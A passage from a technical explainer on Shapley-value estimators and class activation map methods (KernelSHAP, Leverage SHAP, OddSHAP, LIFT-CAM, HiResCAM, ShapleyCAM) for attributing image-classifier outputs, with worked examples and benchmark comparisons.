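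$$\sum_{S \neq \varnothing, N} w(|S|)\Big(v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With all coalitions in the sum, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, a result that Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988.

In the cat game all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight, 1/3. Using the constraint $\phi_A + \phi_B + \phi_C = 8$, the sum to minimise is proportional to

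$$(\phi_A - 6)^2 + \phi_A^2 + (\phi_B - 6)^2 + \phi_B^2 + \phi_C^2 + (\phi_C - 2)^2$$

Without the constraint, the minimum would be at 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7 instead of the required 8. Spreading the missing 1 equally gives 3.33, 3.33 and 1.33. These coefficients are the Shapley values, even though the linear function describes the game poorly. It predicts 3.33 for A alone, when the true worth is 6.

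KernelSHAP reduces computation by using only a random sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to $w$. Sampling makes the estimates biased, but they approach the exact values as the sample grows to include every coalition. According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, Covert and Lee developed an unbiased version and found that its estimates varied much more, so the small bias is usually worth accepting.

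The weights are much larger for very small and very large coalitions. With 512 channels, about 15% of the draws have just one channel present or just one absent. A sample of 51,000 would include each of these 1,024 coalitions about seven times, and the repeat evaluations would give the same result. Practical versions therefore avoid repeats and evaluate all coalitions of a given size when the sample is large enough. They also evaluate the complement of every coalition they draw.

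### Leverage SHAP

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) kept the regression but sampled coalitions by their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much a regression depends on one data point. Computing these scores normally requires the whole table of data, which here has a row for almost every one of the $2^n$ coalitions. But Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition of size $s$ is proportional to $1/\binom{n}{s}$.

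Leverage SHAP samples in proportion to these scores by first picking a size from 1 to $n-1$, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With 512 channels, about 4% of the draws have at most ten channels present or at most ten absent, compared with 43% under KernelSHAP's probabilities. The regression then gives medium-sized coalitions less weight to correct for drawing them more often.

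Write $L(\phi)$ for the weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate $\hat\phi$ satisfies

$$L(\hat\phi) \le (1 + \epsilon)\, L(\phi)$$

after a number of evaluations of order $n \log(n/\delta) + n/(\epsilon\delta)$. The number grows only slightly faster than the number of players. The bound concerns how well the linear function fits the game, and a limit on the error of the Shapley values follows from it. If the game is linear, $L(\phi)$ is zero and the estimate is exact. If players interact strongly, $L(\phi)$ is large and the guarantee permits a larger error.

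Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. The advantage was greatest when there were few evaluations per player.

### PolySHAP, and why pairing helps

If a linear function fits badly, an obvious remedy is to add terms for interactions. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, approximate the game by

$$v(S) \approx v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ T \in \mathcal{I}} \beta_T$$

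where $\mathcal{I}$ is a chosen collection of groups of two or more players. A group's term counts only when all its members are present. After the fit, the members of each group share its coefficient equally, as in the simple games of the uniqueness proof. They prove that this gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes all coalitions, whatever groups $\mathcal{I}$ contains.

The number of terms is the limit, because the regression needs more evaluations than it has coefficients. Sixteen image regions give 120 pairs and 560 triples, which is manageable, but 512 channels give 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples.

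KernelSHAP can account for pairwise interactions without fitting a term for each pair. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that it gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs included, provided that both use the same coalitions together with their complements and the sample is large enough to determine all the coefficients. To see why, we can split an interaction of strength $\beta$ between players $i$ and $j$ into three parts. Player $i$ adds $\beta/2$, player $j$ adds $\beta/2$, and the score loses $\beta/2$ if exactly one of them is present. A linear function can represent the first two parts. The third is the same for a coalition and its complement, since if one has exactly one of the two players, so does the other. It therefore cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

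Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, extended this to larger groups. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If player $i$ gains some amount in the even game by joining $S$, it loses the same amount by joining the coalition of all other players outside $S$. The two cases have equal weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel. Evaluating complements lets the regression fit the odd part without noise from the even part.

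Their estimator, OddSHAP, therefore fits only odd terms. It fits a set of decision trees to the sampled worths, uses them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of players, and includes only those in the regression. By default it allows one coefficient for every ten evaluations. With fewer than ten evaluations per player, it can't fit even the linear terms reliably, so it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

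### Correcting a learned model of the game

A different approach lets the approximation be wrong and then corrects it. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simple model $f$ to the sampled worths. By the linearity axiom,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

If $f$ consists of decision trees, a fast algorithm computes the first term exactly. Sampling then has to estimate only the second term, the Shapley values of $f$'s errors.

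They do this with a method called maximum sample reuse (MSR), which compares a weighted average of the worths of coalitions that include player $i$ with a weighted average for coalitions without $i$. Every evaluation contributes to every player's estimate, but the method is noisy on its own because the noise depends on the size of the worths rather than on the differences between neighbouring coalitions. A logit that hovers around 20 produces a lot of noise even if no channel changes it by more than 0.1. Subtracting a good model $f$ leaves only small errors, which reduces the noise.

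Fitting and correcting on the same coalitions would introduce bias, because a model makes smaller errors on the data it was fitted to. To make the estimates unbiased, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts, fit the model on nine and estimate its errors on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. If $f$ is linear and they use the same coalitions for fitting and correcting, the correction is always zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

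With 40 evaluations per player on eight tabular datasets, the tree version's average error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. At the smallest budgets it did worse than KernelSHAP because there was too little data to fit the trees. The test favours trees in that, for datasets with 30 or more features, the model to be explained was itself a random forest. Exact values would otherwise have been infeasible to compute.

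### Results on image models

The image games in these benchmarks have few players, so exact Shapley values are available for comparison. In one, a vision transformer classifies ImageNet photographs divided into a 4×4 grid, giving 16 regions and 65,536 coalitions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared the estimators at about 100 evaluations per player. The table shows each estimator's average rank, along with its mean squared error on this game and on the largest of their eight games, a tabular one with 101 features.

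| Estimator | Vision transformer, 16 regions | Crime data, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 0.000038 | not run | 3.25 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 0.000010 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

On the vision transformer, the tree-based correction and OddSHAP have nearly the same error, about a tenth that of permutation sampling. PolySHAP does no better than Leverage SHAP there, probably because 1,705 evaluations are few for fitting 696 coefficients. The clearest gains that Fumagalli and colleagues report for PolySHAP with triples are on tabular data.

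OddSHAP's advantage grows with the evaluation budget. At 10,000 evaluations and with roughly 1,000 interaction terms, its error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every game. Below ten evaluations per player, OddSHAP, the tree-based correction and Leverage SHAP perform about equally well, and none is consistently ahead.

Results on tabular data don't necessarily carry over to images. The same benchmark included a method that assumes no interactions among five or more players. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models it could run on, but on the vision transformer its error was more than four times that of permutation sampling. Interactions among many regions evidently matter in deep networks, and estimators that do well on tree models may never have been tested on them.

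Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, similarly criticize tests that use either tiny networks or models with easily computed exact values. Their algorithm extends exact computation to larger games on neural networks. It divides the coalitions into groups, calculates upper and lower limits on a player's gain within each group, and splits the groups further until the limits meet. In the cat game, A's gain is always between 0 and 8. Half of the Shapley weight belongs to coalitions that contain B, where A gains nothing, and the other half to coalitions without B, where A gains 6 or 8. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain B therefore narrows A's value to between 3 and 4. Splitting those without B by whether they contain C makes the limits meet at 3.33. In the worst case, the number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of players.

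### Choosing the next coalition from the results so far

All the estimators so far fix in advance the probability of drawing each coalition. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, choose each coalition based on the previous results. They model the game with a Gaussian process, which predicts every coalition's worth and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model treats two coalitions as similar if they differ only in players that seem to matter little. At each step, the method evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

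In games of 8 to 101 players, including some on vision models, this method gave more accurate estimates than existing methods when few evaluations were possible. But it refits its model after every evaluation, so a run can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) models only the odd part of the game and refits less often, which makes the extra computation up to 1,634 times faster.

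ShapleyOG is on average more accurate than Leverage SHAP, the tree-based correction and OddSHAP at equal total running time, provided that one evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. A large vision model that has to rerun for every set of image regions can meet these conditions. The head of VGG16 runs in about a millisecond at the rate assumed above, so for channels and positions, using the time for more evaluations is usually better. OddSHAP is the strongest candidate there once the budget exceeds ten evaluations per player. For 512 channels, that is about 5,100 evaluations, enough for only ten orders in permutation sampling. This recommendation is an extrapolation, because the largest game in OddSHAP's benchmark has 101 players and the only image game has 16.

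## Channel weights from one backward pass

LIFT-CAM, which Jung and Oh recommend instead of sampling, replaces thousands of runs of the head with one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT traces a network's output back to its inputs and captures contributions that gradients miss.

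### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT compares two runs of a network, one on the real input and one on a reference input, such as all zeros. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between a neuron's real value and its reference value. The method gives each input $x_i$ a contribution $C_i$ so that the contributions add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta y$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is the efficiency axiom for a game in which absent inputs take their reference values.

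To find the contributions, DeepLIFT passes multipliers backwards through the network. The multiplier from a neuron $x$ to a later neuron $t$ is $x$'s contribution to $\Delta t$ divided by $\Delta x$. Two rules are enough for a head made of linear layers and ReLUs:

- Linear rule: if $t = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier for $x_i$ is $w_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both runs and drops out.
- Rescale rule: if $t = f(x)$ is a nonlinear function of a single input, the multiplier is $\Delta t / \Delta x$. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the derivative replaces this ratio.

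Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. For hidden neurons $h_j$ between $x_i$ and $y$,

$$m_{x_i \to y} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to h_j}\, m_{h_j \to y}$$

One backward pass computes all the channel weights. It differs from an ordinary gradient computation only at the nonlinear functions. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope at the neuron's current value with the slope of the straight line from the reference value to the current one.

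In the first cat example, the head computes $y = 4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - a - b) + c$ with $a = b = 4$ and $c = 2$, and both Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM give the face zero. With a reference of zero, the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 4 to −4, a difference of −8, and the ReLU's output goes from 4 to 0, a difference of −4. The multiplier is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so A and B each contribute $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$. C also contributes 2, and all three contributions equal the exact Shapley values.

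DeepLIFT's advantage in this example depends on the bias of 4 inside the ReLU. In a ReLU head with no biases and a zero reference, every neuron has a reference value of zero. The Rescale multiplier is then 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the gradient, so DeepLIFT reduces to multiplying each activation by its gradient.

### LIFT-CAM step by step

LIFT-CAM applies DeepLIFT to the head alone, with the activation maps as its input:

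1. Run the image through the network and store the activation maps $A_k$ and the values of the neurons in the head.
2. Run the head on maps of zeros to get the reference values.
3. Start from the logit of the target class and pass multipliers back to the activation maps, using the Rescale rule at each ReLU. This gives a multiplier $M_k(x,y)$ for every cell of every map.
4. Multiply each cell's activation by its multiplier and add up the results over the whole map. The sum is the channel's weight:

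$$\alpha_k = \sum_{x,y} M_k(x,y)\, A_k(x,y)$$

5. Build the saliency map from these weights with the usual weighted sum.

If $F$ is the logit as a function of the activation maps $A$, the weights and the Shapley values both add up to $F(A) - F(0)$.

The zeros in step 2 replace the activation maps, not the image. DeepLIFT normally computes every neuron's reference value by running a reference image through the network. A black image would usually produce nonzero activation maps because the earlier layers have biases, so the weights would approximate the Shapley values of a different game.

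Jung and Oh also considered DeepSHAP, an extension in the original SHAP paper, which averages DeepLIFT's contributions over several references. With only one reference, it gives the same weights as LIFT-CAM.

Starting from the logit follows Shrikumar and colleagues' general advice for DeepLIFT, because probabilities level off. In their example, the output is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Raising $x_1$ from 50 to 100 and $x_2$ from 0 to 100 cuts $x_1$'s contribution from 0.5 to 0.25.

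The DeepLIFT paper also suggests correcting for evidence that raises every logit by subtracting the average of a component's contributions to all the classes from its contribution to the target logit. In the fur and ears example, this leaves 0.5 for fur and 1 for ears, half their shares of the log-odds, so ears rank first. With the Rescale rule, this still takes one backward pass, starting from the target logit minus the average logit. LIFT-CAM as published uses the target logit without this correction.

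### Why the weights are exact for a linear head

A ResNet's head contains only average pooling and one linear layer, so the logit is a linear function of the activations:

$$F(A) = b + \sum_k \sum_{x,y} W_k(x,y)\, A_k(x,y)$$

Write $c_k = \sum_{x,y} W_k(x,y)\, A_k(x,y)$ for the part that comes from channel $k$. If zeros replace the channels outside a coalition $S$, their parts vanish and the worth is

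$$v(S) = b + \sum_{k \in S} c_k$$

Games of this form are additive. When channel $k$ joins any coalition $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S) = c_k$. The Shapley value is an average of these changes, so it is also $c_k$.

Because the head has no nonlinear function, DeepLIFT's multiplier for each cell is $W_k(x,y)$. Summing $W_k(x,y)\,A_k(x,y)$ over the map gives $\alpha_k = c_k$, so LIFT-CAM's weights are exactly the Shapley values.

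Jung and Oh prove the slightly weaker result that the two sets of weights are equal up to a constant factor, which is enough for a map that is rescaled anyway. The factor is the sum of the Shapley formula's weights over all coalitions that contain channel $k$. The weights for each of the $n$ possible coalition sizes add up to $1/n$, so the factor is 1.

Sampling is unnecessary for such a head, because a single random order gives every Shapley value, as does removing each channel once from the full set. Ablation-CAM divides the drop in the logit from each removal by the original logit, which gives weights of $c_k / y^c$. If the original logit is positive, Ablation-CAM's final map is identical to LIFT-CAM's. Jung and Oh therefore report one row of results for both methods on a ResNet-50.

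The methods still differ in how much computation they need. Ablation-CAM removes the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last block one at a time. But average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so $c_k$ is the weight in the last linear layer times the channel's mean activation. Both are available after a forward pass, so the backward pass is unnecessary.

The game can also be additive when the head isn't linear, as long as no nonlinear function mixes channels. VGG16's head begins with a pooling layer that treats every channel separately, which alone would leave the game additive. The interactions come from the fully connected layers, where each neuron sums inputs from all 512 channels before a ReLU. Using the probability as the score would also create interactions, even in a ResNet, because softmax is nonlinear.

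### A subtraction inside a ReLU

DeepLIFT can be wrong even for a head with one ReLU and two channels. For example, with $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and a reference of zero, the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is 2.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Remove each from the full set | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The Shapley values average each variable's contribution over the two possible orders. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output by 3, and $x_2$ then lowers it by 1. If $x_2$ is added first, the ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the output doesn't change, and $x_1$ then raises it by 2. The averages are 2.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

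In DeepLIFT, the value inside the ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. The contributions are 3 and −1, the same as they would be without the ReLU. They don't reflect that $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1$ is absent.

Removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 2 to 0, and removing $x_2$ raises it from 2 to 3. These effects, 2 and −1, add up to 1 instead of 2. The removal rule correctly measures the effect of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is present but ignores its effect when $x_1$ is absent.

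DeepLIFT's error here comes from chaining the two layers, each of which it handles correctly. The linear layer's division into 3 and −1 is a correct Shapley division of $x_1 - x_2$, and the ReLU has only one input, so there is nothing to divide. The combined result is wrong because the Shapley value of the whole head depends on the ReLU's output for every coalition, and DeepLIFT uses only the full coalition and the empty one.

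With the values swapped, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 0 at both the input and the reference, so the multiplier is zero and DeepLIFT assigns no credit to either channel. Their Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5, because $x_1$ alone would have activated the ReLU. More generally, DeepLIFT passes no credit through a ReLU that is inactive in both runs.

Shrikumar and colleagues knew of this kind of failure and proposed a second rule, RevealCancel. It groups a neuron's inputs into those that push it up and those that push it down, computes Shapley values with the two groups as players, and divides each group's value in proportion to its members' inputs. In the example each group has one member, so the rule gives the exact Shapley values, 2.5 and −0.5.

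RevealCancel doesn't always give exact Shapley values. In the earlier capped face example, $\min(4, a + b)$, setting $a = 6$ and $b = 3$ gives Shapley values of 2.5 and 1.5. Both channels push the neuron in the same direction, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and divides the 4 points in the ratio 6 to 3, which gives 2.67 and 1.33. The Rescale rule gives the same result.

In Shrikumar and colleagues' tests, the better rule depended on the layer. On handwritten digits, RevealCancel was best at choosing which pixels to erase, up to 20% of them, to turn one digit into another. Using Rescale in various layers made the results worse. On simulated DNA sequences, Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer gave less noise than RevealCancel throughout. They argue that a filter that doesn't fire may have received only noise, in which case its inputs should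 get zero even if their Shapley values aren't zero.

RevealCancel seems worth trying in VGG16's head, which mixes channels only in fully connected layers, because it helped in such layers in both tests. Jung and Oh chose Rescale because programmers can implement it by replacing the gradient functions of existing software. Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for PyTorch, supports only Rescale.

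### How close the weights come on VGG16

How much these errors matter depends on how often evidence cancels or saturates in a real head. Jung and Oh tested this in 2021 on three versions of VGG16, trained separately on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Photographs in the last two datasets often contain several labelled objects. On 500 images per dataset, they compared each method's 512 weights with the 10,000-order averages described in the previous section, which they treated as the true Shapley values.

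Their measure was cosine similarity. For two lists of weights $u$ and $w$ it is

$$\frac{\sum_k u_k w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, so differences in overall scale don't affect it. The table includes KernelSHAP with two sample sizes.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
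| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 samples | 0.708 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| KernelSHAP, 5,120 samples | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

The averages over 10,000 orders are a reliable reference. When Jung and Oh repeated the sampling on 100 images per dataset, the mean similarity between separate runs was at least 0.9998.

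A similarity of 0.980 still leaves an error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.980^2}$, or 20%, of the length of the true weight vector, even after the best possible rescaling. On VOC, the error is 40%. Large weights also dominate the similarity measure. In the ReLU example, DeepLIFT's (3, −1) has a similarity of 0.992 to the true (2.5, −0.5), although its second weight is twice the true value.

LIFT-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM is small. Jung and Oh attribute it to Ablation-CAM's weights not adding up to the full score. But cosine similarity ignores scale, so a wrong total alone can't lower it. Ablation-CAM must also get the relative sizes of the weights slightly wrong. The low figure for Grad-CAM partly reflects different units, since its weights are rates of change and Shapley values are amounts of score. Score-CAM's weights are all positive, so they can't match a negative Shapley value.

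The drop from ImageNet to the other datasets probably comes from stronger interactions between channels. If channels didn't interact, any two random orders would give identical weights. When Jung and Oh compared runs that each used a single random order, the mean similarity was 0.876 on ImageNet, but 0.384 on VOC and 0.444 on COCO.

By these figures, if the errors of separate orders are independent, LIFT-CAM is roughly as accurate as an average over three or four random orders on ImageNet, seven on COCO and nine on VOC. Averaging over that many orders takes between 1,800 and 4,400 runs of the head, while LIFT-CAM needs one backward pass. But someone who needs only one map can get better weights from KernelSHAP with 5,120 samples, which takes about five seconds at a thousand runs a second.

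LIFT-CAM loses accuracy as the head gets longer. On ImageNet, its similarity fell from 0.980 at the last convolutional layer to 0.924 one layer earlier and 0.879 two layers earlier. Each step back adds a convolution that mixes channels, followed by a ReLU.

### Transformers and other later networks

Transformers usually also mix channels through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean over all channels at each position and divides by their standard deviation. Removing one channel therefore changes the values of all the others. If only one channel at a position is present, the result is practically the same whether its value is 1 or 100.

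Whether this is a problem for LIFT-CAM depends on which layer the activation maps come from. Swin, an image transformer, ends by normalising its channels, averaging over positions and applying one linear layer. If the maps come from the normalisation's output, the remaining steps are linear, so the proof for ResNets applies unchanged. However, these maps can contain negative values, so zero no longer means that a pattern is missing.

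The original vision transformer classifies from a single extra token, so its image patches can't affect the output after the last attention step, and the maps have to come from an earlier layer. *The Weighting Game* (2022) ran Ablation-CAM on a vision transformer and a Swin model, using maps from the first normalisation layer of the last block. An attention step and further nonlinear layers follow that layer, so ablation and LIFT-CAM are no longer guaranteed to agree with each other or with the Shapley values.

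Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extended DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image model that reads the picture as a sequence and multiplies many of its internal signals together. When two factors $a$ and $b$ change together, the product changes by

$$\Delta(ab) = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b$$

where $a^0$ and $b^0$ are the reference values. Each factor gets the term for its own change and half of the last term, which is the Shapley value for this two-player game. They handle layer normalisation in the same way, as a product of the centred channels and a shared scale. The contributions add up to the change in the logit to within rounding error. But Kakati and Puhan state that the complete result isn't a Shapley division of the network's output, for the same reason as in the ReLU example. In their experiments, the shares of the model's internal mechanisms also failed to predict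 what happened when they intervened on those mechanisms.

One-pass methods seem to have trouble with the softmax in attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a relative of DeepLIFT, on text. On one dataset, the correlation between LRP's scores and the effect of leaving out each input was only 0.22. It rose to 0.52 when LRP stopped passing relevance through the softmax. This test compares LRP with the removal rule, which leaves out one input at a time, rather than with Shapley values. Still, it suggests that LIFT-CAM's accuracy on VGG16 may not carry over to a head with attention.

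Later comparisons cover more architectures but don't repeat the 2021 test. Cai says that DeepLIFT's precision limits LIFT-CAM's accuracy, but leaves the method out of experiments on 12 networks, four of them Swin models. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) includes ordinary DeepLIFT alongside ShapleyCAM on four networks, including a Swin, and compares the maps with the known positions of shapes in artificial images. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists LIFT-CAM in a review of 57 papers, but takes its figures from the original publications.

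The VGG16 results may not generalise to other architectures. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues benchmarked 11 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, and the rankings changed significantly with the architecture. Before relying on the faster LIFT-CAM for a new network with a nonlinear head, it is still practical to run Jung and Oh's check, which compares LIFT-CAM's weights with Shapley values estimated by sampling for a few hundred images.

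## Weights from a Taylor expansion

LIFT-CAM compares the head's output on the real activations with its output on zeros, while ShapleyCAM needs only the derivatives of the score at the real activations. ShapleyCAM treats positions as the players and replaces absent ones with zeros. Cai approximates the worth function with a Taylor expansion, which estimates the function around one point from its value and derivatives there. The expansion is simple enough for its Shapley values to have a formula, so the method doesn't evaluate any coalitions.

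The list of all activations in the layer is $x$, and $x_j$ is the same list with zeros everywhere except at position $j$, so $x = \sum_j x_j$. Keeping only the activations in a coalition $S$ gives $x_S = \sum_{j \in S} x_j$, and the coalition's worth is $U(x_S)$, where $U$ is the score. Cai uses the ReST score, which is the logit plus the log-probability, but the derivation works for any differentiable score.

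### First order: gradient times activation

The first-order expansion around the full activations is

$$U(x_S) \approx U(x) + g \cdot (x_S - x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score at $x$, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. When position $j$ joins a coalition, $x_S$ grows by $x_j$ and the estimate rises by $g \cdot x_j$, whichever positions are already there. Every marginal contribution of $j$ is the same, so their average is too:

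$$\phi_j = g \cdot x_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A_k(j)}\, A_k(j)$$

A map of these values already had a name, HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced it without any game theory, to fix a fault in Grad-CAM's averaging step. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and the logit is three times the left activation minus the right one:

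| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient of 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The logit is 5, and HiResCAM divides it correctly. Grad-CAM gives the right side a positive value even though that side lowers the logit. Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel, so each weighted map either keeps the pattern of the activation map or inverts all of it.

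If one fully connected layer directly follows the last convolutional layer, the logit is linear in the activations and the expansion is exact. Each cell of a HiResCAM map is then the exact Shapley value of its position for the logit. Draelos and Carin built two such networks and found that Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes in their dataset. HiResCAM's error was zero by definition, because it calculates the contributions exactly as the network does. On chest CT scans, some Grad-CAM maps made it seem that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

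Draelos and Carin do not make that guarantee for heads with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16's. Cai proves that HiResCAM gives the Shapley values of the linear approximation for those heads, but the theorem does not bound the difference between the approximation and the real game.

### Keeping the shares or keeping the maps

Cai calls the framework the Content Reserved Game-theoretic Explainer. It applies whenever a position's value has the form $\sum_k W_k(j)\,A_k(j)$, and it distinguishes explainers by what they do with $W_k(j)$:

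- A Type-I explainer uses $W_k(j)$ as it is. Each cell of the map is then the position's Shapley value. HiResCAM is the first-order example.
- A Type-II explainer replaces $W_k(j)$ with its average over all positions. The map then keeps more of the activation maps' content, but its cells are generally no longer Shapley values. Grad-CAM is the first-order example.
- An Optimal explainer is one for which the two coincide, because $W_k(j)$ is already the same at every position.

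The last case occurs just before global average pooling, where all gradients within a channel are equal because the rest of the network receives only the mean of each activation map. "Optimal" refers to this agreement, not to accuracy, since the values may still come from a poor approximation of the score.

Averaging also requires information beyond what the game between positions determines. A position's Shapley value fixes the sum $\sum_k W_k(j)\,A_k(j)$, but many sets of weights with different averages give the same sum. Using the gradient amounts to treating every cell of every channel as a player and then adding up the cells at each position. This is a natural choice, but the fairness axioms for positions don't require it.

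### Second order: subtracting half the curvature

The first-order expansion assumes that a position adds the same amount to every coalition, so it can't represent interactions. The second-order expansion adds a term with the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the score at $x$:

$$U(x_S) \approx U(x) + g \cdot (x_S - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_S - x)^\top H\,(x_S - x)$$

Cai derives the Shapley values by summing over coalitions. Random orders lead to the same result more quickly:

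1. Suppose position $j$ has just arrived, and let $r$ be the activations of all the positions still to come. The absent part was $r + x_j$ before $j$ arrived and is $r$ afterwards.
2. Putting both into the expansion and subtracting gives $j$'s marginal contribution:

$$g \cdot x_j - x_j^\top H r - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_j^\top H x_j$$

3. Any other position comes after $j$ in half of all orders, so the average of $r$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_j)$.
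4. Substituting this average cancels the terms in which $x_j$ appears twice:

$$\phi_j = g \cdot x_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_j^\top H x = \sum_k \big[g - \tfrac{1}{2} H x\big]_k(j)\; A_k(j)$$

The weight $W_k(j)$ is therefore the gradient minus half the product of the Hessian and the activations. Cai uses it in three methods, each of which corresponds to an existing first-order one:

| Weight | Used position by position | Averaged over each map | Negative products set to zero before adding channels |
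|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM Elementwise |
| Gradient minus half of $Hx$ | ShapleyCAM-H | ShapleyCAM | ShapleyCAM-E |

The methods in the last column don't show Shapley values even for the approximated game, because they discard negative products before summing. If two channels contribute 3 and −2 at a position, the position's value is 1, but these methods give 3. Cai argues from the framework that ReLU should come after the sum, which is an argument against ShapleyCAM-E.

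A small example shows what the correction does. Let two positions have one activation each, and let the score be

$$U = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the score is 4. Either position alone scores 1, so each contributes 1 if added first and 3 if added second, and its Shapley value is the average, 2. The gradient is $1 + 2 = 3$ for each position, so the first-order shares are 3 and 3. These add up to 6 instead of 4 because both include the full interaction, which is worth 2. The second derivative between the two positions is 2, so both entries of $Hx$ are 2. Subtracting half of each entry from the first-order shares gives 2 and 2, which match the Shapley values exactly because the score has no terms beyond the second order.

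The correction also matters for a position on its own. With a single position and $U = x^2$, the score at $x = 1$ is 1 and the gradient is 2, so gradient times activation gives twice the score. The second-order share is $2 - 1 = 1$.

For a quadratic score, the weight $g - \tfrac{1}{2}Hx$ equals the gradient at $x/2$, where every activation has half its real value. First-order methods measure the effect of each activation when everything else is present, whereas in the random orders used to define the Shapley value, only half of the other players are present on average.

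### Why one more backward pass is enough

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 × 196 = 100,352 activations, so its Hessian has about 10 billion entries and would take up 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. ShapleyCAM never builds the Hessian because its formula needs only the Hessian-vector product $Hx$, which has one entry per activation.

Software can compute the product $Hx$ with two backward passes. The first pass gives the gradient $g$. The program then takes the dot product of $g$ and the activations $x$, treating $x$ as constant in this multiplication. The second pass computes the gradient of the result, which is $Hx$.

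In *New CAM Method*, the online discussion through which ShapleyCAM was added to the pytorch-grad-cam library, Cai (2025) explains that the program must keep a record of the first backward pass to differentiate through it. Ordinary Grad-CAM can discard that record.

### Coalitions far from the full image

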